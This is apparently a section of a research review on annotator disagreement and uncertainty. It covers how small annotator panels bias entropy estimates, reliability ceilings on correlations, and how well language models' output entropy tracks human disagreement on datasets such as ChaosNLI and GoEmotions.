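One vote per person is not enough to estimate either part. If we ask everyone twice and they do not remember their first answer, wavering people will repeat it about half the time and convinced people will repeat it every time. Real panels probably fall in between, since Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed about a quarter of their answers after two weeks. How consistent a person is can also depend on what they are judging. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places both times but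 chose different labels, though this is evidence from only one reader.

People who change an answer may have been confident on both occasions. Similarly, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) points out that annotators who are perfectly reliable and fully confident may still choose different labels from one another. Researchers can measure doubt by asking about it directly. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image. On average, 14% of an image's annotators were unsure about at least one digit when the image showed an ordinary handwritten digit, compared with 42% when a computer had generated the image to be ambiguous. Researchers could use data like this to check whether model entropy correlates with people's doubt, their disagreement or both.

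If every annotator is unsure whether a post is hateful, clearer guidelines or more context may help. But if two groups are each certain and disagree, somebody has to decide whose judgment the dataset should reflect. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has a related limitation, because one set of votes may contain subgroups and the overall distribution may not represent any of them. A model that matches this distribution perfectly could still be wrong about what each group thinks.

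### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A model's entropy has a similar problem, because it can come from ambiguity in the question or from the model's own ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can separate these causes if it uses only the model's probabilities. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's distribution. The model's total uncertainty, its cross-entropy, has two parts:

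cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The entropy H(p*) measures how ambiguous the question is. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of p*<sub>k</sub> log(p*<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>). It is zero when the model's distribution matches p* and grows as the model's distribution gets further from p*, so it measures the model's ignorance.

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If the true distribution is also even, KL is zero and all the uncertainty is ambiguity. If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero, KL is 1 bit and all the uncertainty is ignorance. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score calculated from them alone is too. The same argument works for any distribution over K answers. If the true distribution equals the model's, KL is zero. But the model must give at least one answer a probability of 1/K or less,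 and if that answer is the only correct one, KL is at least log K.

Tomov and colleagues also tested how well various measures detect ignorance, including semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning before calculating entropy. They calculated how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer. On two sets of questions with several possible answers, it scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on one and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other.

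These results depend on the true distribution, which the researchers estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that always answers Elsa would be right every time, but by this definition it is ignorant because it never answers Anna. The proof does not depend on Wikipedia, however, and also applies to entropy correlation. Without human labels, a 50-50 prediction cannot show whether people would split or the model doesn't know.

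Goloburda and colleagues found that different kinds of ambiguity can push uncertainty scores in opposite directions. If a question asks for any one of N equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 1/N, so its entropy is log N even though it has no gap in its knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also notes that a model can know the answer and still give varied responses. When questions were vague, models often settled on one reading, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. All 16 scores became less useful when the researchers added either kind of question.

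Some defenders of uncertainty scores reply that the scores work well on the questions they were designed for. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that ambiguity is negligible in carefully prepared factual datasets, though it accepts that some will remain. Tomov and colleagues also prove that high entropy implies ignorance when each question has exactly one correct answer, which supports this reply. But it is little help for studying disagreement, where researchers often choose questions because people disagree about them.

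Other researchers use more information than a single set of probabilities. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, have a model write several clarified versions of a question, then sample answers to each version. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could mean which team or which player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the team version and "Yogi Berra" to the player version, its answers vary only between versions, so the method attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity. It attributes variation among answers to the same version to ignorance. The researchers report that their method outperforms earlier ones at detecting ambiguous questions and at predicting whether answers are correct.

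In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object that this method still depends on what the model knows. An ambiguous question can look clear if the model lacks knowledge and gives the same guess for every version, while a clear question can look ambiguous if trivial changes in wording change the model's answers. They therefore calculate entropy over the interpretations instead of the answers. Their method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers and 50% for chance. The improvement is small, and neither approach is reliable enough to use on its own. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a more modest approach, adding a separate ambiguity signal to the usual uncertainty score when predicting errors.

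The most promising reply for entropy correlation comes from Ahdritz and colleagues, who use several human labels per item. In their example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast for each of many X-rays. Every X-ray may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per X-ray, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent labels, doctors will disagree on about half of the ambiguous X-rays and none of the clear ones. The researchers prove that a model calibrated on such groups of labels gives correct estimates of ambiguity on average, across all the items that receive the same prediction. They tested the method on images.

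Researchers could run a similar check on existing datasets with repeated annotation by taking all the items on which a language model is split 50-50 and measuring how often two annotators disagree. If they disagree about half the time, the model is uncertain where people are divided. If they almost never disagree, the model is uncertain about questions that people find clear. The check applies to groups of items and cannot show whether the model is right about any one of them. It also does not show why the model is uncertain where people are divided, so the controls for difficulty, length and training data are still needed.

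## Repeated annotation and the accuracy of human entropy

Human entropy calculated from only a few labels can vary widely depending on who gave them. Suppose 80% of people would call a post offensive and 20% would not, so the true entropy is 0.72 bits. If five people chosen at random label the post, they all agree about 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> + 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.328), which gives a human entropy of zero in the dataset. They split four to one about 42% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits, and three to two about 26% of the time, which gives 0.97 bits.

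These errors also change the order of the items. If only 5% of people would dissent on a second post, its true entropy is 0.29 bits. With five people labeling each post, the more disputed post gets the higher entropy only about 57% of the time. The two posts tie about 34% of the time and are in the wrong order about 8% of the time, so even a model that predicted both true entropies exactly would often seem wrong.

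### Why small panels understate disagreement

On average, the errors make the measured entropy too low. Over many panels of five, the 80-20 post has a mean entropy of 0.55 bits instead of 0.72. Because entropy rises fastest when the first few people dissent, a panel with too few dissenters underestimates entropy by more than a panel with equally many extra dissenters overestimates it.

A short calculation gives the approximate size of this bias. With n annotators, the observed share of label k has a variance of p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>)/n around its true value p<sub>k</sub>. The curvature of the entropy formula at that point, its second derivative, is −1/p<sub>k</sub>. Multiplying the two, halving the result and adding up over K labels gives

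bias ≈ −½ Σ (1 − p<sub>k</sub>)/n = −(K − 1)/(2n) nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. With three labels, the maximum entropy is 1.58 bits. The bias is −0.2 nats (−0.29 bits) with five annotators and −0.01 nats (−0.014 bits) with 100, which is small enough to ignore.

K counts only the labels that someone would choose. If everyone would choose the same label, K is 1 and there is no bias. The formula is inaccurate when there are many labels and few votes. For 28 equally likely labels and three annotators, it gives a bias of −6.5 bits, although the true entropy is only 4.8 bits. Inoshita (2026) simulated this case in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* and found a bias of −3.3 bits.

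The bias also appears in real data. When Riedler and colleagues removed one of the five votes on each text item, mean entropy fell from 0.468 to 0.430 bits. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the formula implies, that drop suggests a mean of about 0.62 bits for a very large panel.

Small panels tend to underestimate entropy, so a model that matched the whole population exactly would show an entropy gap of up to about 0.29 bits against panels of five and look too undecided. Rho can change too, because disputed items lose a lot of entropy while clear ones lose none, whereas an equal loss on every item would not affect it. If some items in a dataset have more annotators than others, those items will tend to have higher measured entropies even when people disagree about all the items equally.

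The simplest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the estimated entropy, where K is the number of labels that appear in the votes. It adds zero when the vote is unanimous, so the 80-20 post still has an estimated entropy of zero a third of the time. With five votes and three labels, the correction also leaves the five possible splits in the same order by entropy, so rho does not change.

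Inoshita's main method also uses information from other items, by estimating how often each label occurs and which labels tend to occur together across the whole dataset. A text with three votes for one emotion can then receive some probability for another emotion that often occurs with it. This can change how items rank by entropy, but part of each item's entropy then comes from a statistical model of the dataset rather than from the people who read that item.

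The estimated entropy depends heavily on the method used. Inoshita applied several methods to the same votes from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each, after grouping the labels into seven classes. The mean entropy was 0.71 bits without a correction, 1.33 bits with the main method and 1.55 bits with another published method.

Inoshita tried to find the lowest error rate any classifier could reach when scored against a randomly chosen annotator. For one text, this is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular label. The estimate for GoEmotions was 0.26 without a correction and 0.39 with a method designed to give an upper limit. A publicly available classifier had an error rate of 0.39, which leaves plenty of room for improvement under the first estimate and none under the second. When Inoshita also tried to remove careless labels,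 estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The study's only firm claim is that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

In simulations with three or five annotators per item, the uncorrected method's 95% interval missed the true minimum error in all 100 datasets. The main method was almost unbiased, but the test favoured it because Inoshita generated the data from the same family of distributions that it assumes.

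### Whether disagreement persists in larger panels

A larger panel is worth paying for only if another group of people would disagree in a similar way. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to mark how likely the hypothesis was on a slider from −50 (definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true). After they removed unreliable workers and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

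People's ratings should form one bell curve around a single answer if they differ only because people use the slider imprecisely, but should have two peaks if people understand the sentences in two different ways. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

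One curve was enough for most pairs, but for about 20% of them a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Extra curves rarely made the predictions worse. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Some of the 20% may not be real splits, because a second curve can also fit a single lopsided peak, which a slider with fixed ends easily produces. But random slips alone would not explain why the extra curves predicted other people's ratings.

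Disagreement rose with more context in a separate experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had expected it to fall. People judged single words, whole sentences containing those words, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their standardised ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could raise the variance without any real difference of opinion. The evidence for separate peaks in the ratings was stronger for sentences than for words, but no stronger for paragraphs than for sentences.

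### What 100 labels per item revealed

A year later, Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of its 4,645 items. Besides the SNLI and MNLI items described earlier, it includes 1,532 from abductive NLI, a task in which annotators read the beginning and end of a very short story and choose which of two events better explains how one led to the other. The new majority label differed from the original on 11% of the abductive items, compared with 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI rates were higher partly because Nie and colleagues chose disputed items from those two collections but relabelled the whole abductive development set.

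In a pilot study, the researchers collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The mean entropy was 0.31 bits, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. That corresponds to about 5 or 6 dissenters in 100, so a few people often disagree even when the first five annotators were unanimous. Carelessness could explain much of this disagreement, though. In the main study, annotators gave the agreed label on about 92% of the hidden check items, and an error rate of 8% would by itself produce about 0.40 bits of entropy.

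To test how repeatable the label distributions are, Nie and colleagues had a separate panel of people provide another 100 labels per item for 200 random items from each of the three sources. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two panels and compared it with the distance between the first panel and nine fine-tuned models.

| Source of items | Second human panel | Closest model | Equal probability for every label |
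|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.061 | 0.220 | 0.383 |
| MNLI | 0.070 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Abductive NLI | 0.042 | 0.213 | 0.321 |

On MNLI, no model did better than a baseline that gives all three labels the same probability. The models date from 2018 to 2020 and were trained on single labels, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The distances between the human panels are still useful because they show how small a distance is achievable with 100 human votes.

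A hundred votes are not always enough to determine which label is most popular. The second panel had the same majority label as the first on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) counts 28 ChaosNLI items on which the top labels are tied. This instability helps to explain why the models' accuracy fell as human entropy rose, because another 100 people might have chosen a different "correct" answer on the most disputed items.

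### How many annotators are enough

Kohli used ChaosNLI to imitate cheaper datasets. For each of 2,179 training items, Kohli randomly drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the item's votes and calculated a label distribution from them. Kohli then trained DeBERTa, a small language model that had already learned NLI from single labels, to reproduce these distributions by minimising the KL divergence. For each number of votes, Kohli made five draws and trained five models on each. The human entropies of the test items always came from all 100 votes.

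Compared with a baseline trained on majority labels, the same model trained on distributions from 100 votes had a lower KL divergence (0.135 versus 0.232) and a higher Pearson entropy correlation (0.65 versus 0.48). The table shows how much of each improvement smaller panels achieved. The last column, which involves no model, gives the correlation between entropies calculated from the smaller panel and those from all 100 votes.

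| Annotators per item | Share of KL gain | Share of entropy correlation gain | Correlation with 100-vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 0.85 |

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, and three people may never choose the less popular labels.

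Another of Kohli's experiments suggests that 81% is less impressive than it sounds. Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it equally over all labels, without extra annotators. In the best case it lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, more than half the improvement from 100 votes. It did not improve the entropy correlation, because it treats every item alike. Much of the early gain on KL divergence therefore comes from making the model less certain in general rather than from learning which items people dispute.

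The last column matters most for testing a model. Entropies from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with entropies from 100 votes. DeBERTa, trained only on majority labels, reached 0.48, so its ranking of disputed items was slightly better than one based on three people per item. Ten votes per item gave a higher correlation than any version of the model. The column slightly overstates the accuracy of the small panels, because their votes are also among the 100.

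During training, noise in individual items partly averages out. The model trained on three votes per item still reached an entropy correlation of 0.57 on new items. The noise doesn't average out in the same way during testing, because each item's noisy human entropy is compared only with the model's entropy for that item.

The figure for twenty annotators fell from 89% to 78% when Kohli used a larger model, RoBERTa-large, and was 90% on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each labelled as safe or unsafe by about 70 people. With three annotators, the two measures differed by around 30 percentage points in all these experiments. Adding a small constant to every vote count roughly halved this difference, so some of it came from labels that received no votes by chance.

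Methods for cleaning labels can make estimates of human entropy less accurate. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how reliable each annotator is. On DICES-990, Kohli found that it gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the items. With twenty annotators, entropies from the raw votes had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the full panel. After cleaning, the correlation was 0.30.

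*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) also arrives at about 20 annotators, but for polarisation. It measures this by how far the votes on a rating scale form separate peaks. When panels of different sizes were drawn repeatedly, the results became steadier as panels grew, but only slightly beyond 20. Some variation remained at every panel size. The measure is undefined for two annotators and hardly useful for three, and only the DICES datasets had enough votes per item to test large panels. Since the two studies measured different things, their agreement on 20 is weak evidence for a common threshold.

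### The reliability ceiling

A noisy human side lowers the entropy correlation of every model, including a perfect one. Let H be the true human entropy of an item and M the model's true entropy. Researchers observe each with some error:

h = H + e and m = M + f

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they make the observed entropies more spread out but do not change how the two vary together, their covariance. The reliability R of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items. For the human side, R<sub>h</sub> = Var(H)/Var(h), so the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by √R<sub>h</sub>. The same holds for the model. Putting both into the formula for Pearson's correlation gives

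observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R<sub>h</sub> × R<sub>m</sub>)

A perfect model has a true correlation of 1, so the highest measured correlation it could be expected to reach is the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If the human reliability is 0.5 and the model's is 0.8, this reliability ceiling is √0.4, or about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.6 would then give a measured correlation of about 0.38.

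The model's entropy has a reliability of 1 if it is calculated from exact token probabilities for a fixed prompt. Its reliability is lower if it is estimated from sampled answers, because ten sampled answers are as noisy as ten votes from people with the same probabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the two-sided formula to judgments of whether images look authentic, and estimates the model's reliability from the agreement between ten variants of the same model.

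The formula can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines whether irrelevant text disrupts different language models on the same questions. On one benchmark, every model's measurements had a reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models should still have measured at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise alone could not account for them.

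To estimate the human reliability, researchers usually split the annotators of each item into two random halves, calculate a score from each half and correlate the two sets of scores. This gives the reliability of half a panel, which is lower than that of the full panel. The Spearman-Brown formula makes the adjustment. Averaging n ratings divides the variance of their errors by n, so if one rating has a reliability of R<sub>1</sub>, the average of n ratings has

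R<sub>n</sub> = nR<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (n − 1)R<sub>1</sub>)

If r is the correlation between the two halves of a panel, the estimated reliability of the full panel is 2r/(1 + r). The result varies with how the panel is split, so researchers average over many splits. The version in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) also sets the noise ceiling to zero if the average is negative.

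Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, provide a worked case. People rated how safe they would feel at the places shown in 494 street photographs, with an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph. The correlation between random halves was 0.356:

- Reliability of the full panel: 2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525
- Reliability ceiling: √0.525 = 0.72

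The paper gives the ceiling as 0.737, slightly more than its own reliability figure implies. The software's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the mean ratings, about 36% of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the shortfall. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that the ceiling would rise from 0.37 with one rating per photograph to 0.87 with twenty.

These formulas work well for averages of ratings. In *SCRIBE* (2026), splitting four raters into halves gave ceilings within 0.005 of those from a different method of estimating reliability. Entropy fits the formulas' assumptions less well because it is not an average of individual ratings. A single vote always has zero entropy, so R<sub>1</sub> has no meaning, and two votes can give only 0 or 1 bit. Splitting a panel of five into groups of two and three therefore leaves very little variation to correlate.

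The errors also depend on the true entropy. If everyone agrees about an item, every panel gives an entropy of exactly zero, while panels rating an 80-20 item can give almost any entropy. Kohli's figures show the effect. With the 100-vote entropies taken as the truth, the reliability with three annotators is 0.44<sup>2</sup>, or 0.19. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts a correlation of 0.67 for ten annotators, but the actual figure was 0.74. Starting from ten annotators, it predicts 0.84 for twenty, close to the actual 0.85, so the main danger is in extrapolating from very small panels.

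The square-root formula is only a rough guide for Spearman's rho, which compares ranks. An error in an item's entropy can change its rank a great deal when many other items have similar entropy, but the same error may not change its rank at all when few do. Small panels also produce many ties, which the derivation ignores.

Drawing small panels from a large one avoids most of these problems. The last column of Kohli's table estimates the ceiling, because entropies from 100 votes are close to those a perfect model would give. Even a perfect model would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.44 with three-vote entropies on these items. The ceiling may be higher in an ordinary dataset, where a mix of clear and disputed items makes the true entropies vary more.

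Another of Kohli's results provides a check on the ceiling of 0.85 for twenty annotators. The majority-label model had an entropy correlation of 0.49 when human entropy was computed from all 100 votes. Multiplying 0.49 by the ceiling predicts a correlation of 0.42 with only 20 annotators, and Kohli measured 0.43 for the same kind of model.

Some studies call the raw correlation between two halves of the human sample the ceiling, but a model can exceed it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas et al., 2026) ranked 22 survey questions by how much the answers of employed and unemployed people differed. The rankings from two halves of the human sample had a rho of 0.55, while the model's predictions reached 0.57 against the full sample. The square-root method would put the ceiling at about 0.84. When the questions were ranked by the variance of their answers,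 the halves had a rho of 0.92 and the model reached only 0.31, so noise in the human data cannot explain the model's poor result.

Another standard is the agreement between one person and the rest of the panel. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) treats this as the level of a typical human, which a good model can beat because it does not share one person's quirks. Entropy has no equivalent standard, because a single label from one person has no spread.

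Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the true correlation but also magnifies the uncertainty. If the ceiling is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.20 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.30 becomes 0.40 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Uncertainty about the ceiling widens the interval further. Reliability also doesn't indicate why people disagree. If a confusing instruction misleads a third of every panel, the resulting entropy is highly repeatable and is treated as real in the formula.

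## Single models compared with annotators

Most studies that compare one model at a time with annotators find a weak positive correlation, often around 0.2. These figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the studies measure disagreement in different ways and get the model's distribution from different sources.

Inoshita and colleagues asked models which emotions Reddit comments express, and Riedler and colleagues had models label NLI items based on a caption or a photograph. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) studied moral values in tweets, Reddit posts and short arguments. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) tested classifiers of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4's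 explanations of grades to predict when two human graders would disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined judgments of chatbot answers.

| Study | People per item | Measure of human disagreement | Source of the model's distribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and colleagues | 3 to 5 | Entropy over 28 labels | 40 sampled answers, each a list of emotions | Spearman |
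| Riedler and colleagues | 5 | Entropy over 3 labels | Probabilities of the answer letters | Spearman |
| Falk and Lapesa | 3 to 5 | Yes-or-no entropy for each label, averaged | Classifier probabilities or 30 samples | Spearman |
| Alies and colleagues | About 3 to 6 | Entropy over 2 or 9 labels | Classifier probabilities | Pearson |
| Iyer and colleagues | 2 | Gap between two scores | Six sampled explanations, grouped by meaning | Spearman |
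| Wang and colleagues | 2 or more | Standard deviation of judgments | Probabilities of the answer tokens | Spearman |

Only the first three studies report Spearman's rho between human and model label entropies. But they differ in how they handle items that can have several labels at once, which changes what the entropy measures.

### Emotions in Reddit comments

Inoshita and colleagues gave 2,000 comments from GoEmotions to four models they had not trained for the task. They sampled 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperatures, and pooled them to get the model's distribution for that comment. For comparison, they used the output probabilities of a RoBERTa classifier that another developer had trained on GoEmotions.

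| Model | Rho (95% interval) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Divergence after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.228 (0.191 to 0.271) | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 (0.165 to 0.248) | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 (0.178 to 0.261) | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 (0.196 to 0.277) | 0.453 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.471 | 0.299 | |

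The intervals for the four untrained models overlap, so the study does not support ranking them by rho. All four correlations are clearly above zero but have limited practical use. Suppose a labelling project sent annotators the quarter of comments with the highest model entropy. If model entropy and annotator entropy both roughly followed bell curves, a rho of 0.22 would mean that about 35% of those comments were among the most disputed quarter, compared with 25% if the project chose comments at random. With RoBERTa's rho, about 47% would be.

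Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, like Qwen3-8B, had a lower rho at temperature zero than at higher temperatures:

| Model | Rho at 0 | Rho at 0.3 | Rho at 0.7 | Rho at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.114 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.210 |

At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, had a lower rho than Llama, an open model. The results therefore don't support Inoshita and colleagues' description of the differences at that temperature as a gap between commercial and open models. By temperature 1, all four models had a rho between 0.20 and 0.21. Divergence from the human distributions kept falling as the temperature rose, even where rho had stopped improving.

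Rho is above zero even at temperature zero, where a model nearly always repeats its top answer, probably because the prompt told the models to select all the emotions that apply. If a model answers "annoyance" ten times, its entropy is zero. If it answers "annoyance, disapproval" ten times, each label gets half of the distribution and the entropy is 1 bit, rising to 1.58 bits with three labels.

At temperature zero, model entropy may largely reflect the number of labels in the model's answer. GPT-5.4-mini's rho of 0.216 would then mean that it tends to list more emotions for comments that people disagree about. The number of emotions is useful information about a comment, but it doesn't measure uncertainty, since a comment can clearly express both sadness and love. Human entropy has the same problem. If every annotator chooses both sadness and love, they agree completely, but the entropy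 is 1 bit. At higher temperatures, model entropy combines the number of labels per answer with the variation between answers. Asking for exactly one emotion would separate these two effects in the model's entropy.

The choice of comments probably raised the correlations, because the sample has a larger share of extreme cases than the whole dataset, which makes the items easier to rank. In the dataset, all annotators chose the same emotion for 13.6% of comments, and no two annotators shared a label on 6.3%. Each of these groups makes up 25% of the sample. We can roughly estimate the effect by scoring full agreement as 0, partial agreement as 1 and full disagreement as 2, and assuming that model entropy rises equally with each step. The sample is then about 1.6 times as spread out as the dataset, so a rho of 0.22 in the sample corresponds to about 0.14 in the dataset, and RoBERTa's would fall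 from 0.47 to about 0.32. The real drop is probably smaller, because human entropy also varies among comments with partial agreement.

Panel size also affects the ranking. If each annotator chooses one label and no two choose the same one, the entropy is 1.58 bits with three annotators and 2.32 bits with five.

### Why Qwen3-8B is closer without ranking better

Qwen3-8B's divergence from the human distributions was clearly lower than that of the other untrained models, but its rho was about the same. The difference in divergence seems to come largely from how often it answered "neutral". GPT-5.4-mini used that label about 12 percentage points less than the annotators did and Llama about 14 points less, while Qwen used it 16 points more. Llama also overused "disapproval" by 27 points, compared with only 2 for Qwen. Apart from "neutral", Qwen's overall use of each label was close to the annotators'.

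Much of Qwen's advantage was on clear comments. Where all annotators agreed, its divergence was 0.31, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for the other three. Where no two annotators shared a label, it was 0.57, compared with 0.63 to 0.65. A model can get closer to people's answers in this way without getting better at identifying which comments they disagree about.

Inoshita and colleagues also tried to correct the models' distributions after the fact. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the comments, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups so that every comment was tested once. Temperature scaling fits one temperature for the whole dataset. Bias correction subtracts each label's average overuse. Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the expected human rate and never falls as the model's rate rises.

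Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models, reducing their divergence by 12% to 14%. Both it and bias correction made Qwen slightly worse, and temperature scaling lowered Qwen's divergence only from 0.453 to 0.449. No corrected model came close to RoBERTa's 0.299. The researchers say isotonic regression also improved the entropy correlation, but give no figures.

The models did best on emotions that people express with particular words. For gratitude, the model's share and the annotators' share correlated at 0.63 to 0.76 across comments, compared with 0.06 to 0.18 for realisation. Across the 28 labels, a score for how closely each emotion is tied to its wording correlated at 0.51 with the models' success. A comment containing "thank you" is easy for both people and models to label, so obvious wording could also account for some of the entropy correlation.

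Parts of the study were repeated on EmoBank, a collection of sentences that people rated for pleasantness, excitement and control. This comparison used people's average ratings, so it did not test whether the models can predict which sentences people would disagree about.

### Whether RoBERTa had seen the comments

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on the task, not model size, closes the gap with people. Their comparison does not test this cleanly, because the measurement changed along with the training. RoBERTa's distribution came from its probabilities, while the other models' distributions came from sampled lists of emotions. The study also included no large open model, and both commercial models were the small versions of their families.

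A more serious concern is that RoBERTa may have been trained on the test comments. Its developer used the full GoEmotions training set, and Inoshita and colleagues describe their 2,000 comments as a sample of the whole collection, without mentioning a held-out part. The overlap could also have been uneven, because a training set built from agreed labels would leave out any comment on which no two annotators agreed. RoBERTa's training data would then have included many of the clear comments and none of the most disputed ones. Classifiers are usually more confident about texts they were trained on, so this difference alone could produce a positive correlation. Testing RoBERTa only on comments outside its training set would show whether the correlation remains without the overlap.

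Whether RoBERTa had already seen the comments also affects how we interpret the other models' results. With only three to five votes per comment, noise in the votes may put a low ceiling on the correlation a model can reach. If RoBERTa reached 0.47 on new comments, that noise cannot explain why the other models stayed near 0.22. Its score is much weaker evidence about the ceiling if it had already seen the comments.

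Alies and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also used GoEmotions but tested their classifiers on comments kept out of training. They reduced the dataset to nine labels and trained three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A single classifier trained on majority labels had an average Pearson correlation of only 0.084 with human entropy, and classifiers trained on the annotators' full label distributions reached 0.375. These figures give some reason to doubt the 0.471 but do not refute it, because Alies and colleagues did not add extra comments from the extremes. By the rough estimate above, that difference alone could explain why 0.375 is lower.

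### Ensembles of classifiers on subjective text

Alies and colleagues asked whether a classifier could detect disagreement without training on label distributions. A single classifier is often too confident for this, so they tried three standard ways to get better uncertainty estimates.

A deep ensemble is a group of classifiers that start from different random settings and train separately. Researchers average their probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average. Suppose three classifiers give a film review a 0.99 probability of being positive and two give it 0.01. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, but the average probability is about 0.60, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Monte Carlo dropout does something similar with one classifier by switching off random parts of the network, predicting several times and averaging the results. The third method is label smoothing,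 which Kohli also tested.

| Method | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

The figures are Pearson correlations, averaged over the three types of model. Ensembles more than doubled the correlation on emotions and film reviews, but only to about 0.2. None of the three methods worked well on hate speech. Human entropy takes very few values there, because about three annotators gave each post a yes-or-no label. This coarseness cannot explain the poor results, since classifiers trained on label distributions reached 0.375 on the same posts.

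Label smoothing again brought the model's distributions closer to the annotators' but did little to improve the ranking of examples by entropy. On film reviews, it reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.150 to 0.084. The ensemble reduced it only to 0.115 but had the higher entropy correlation.

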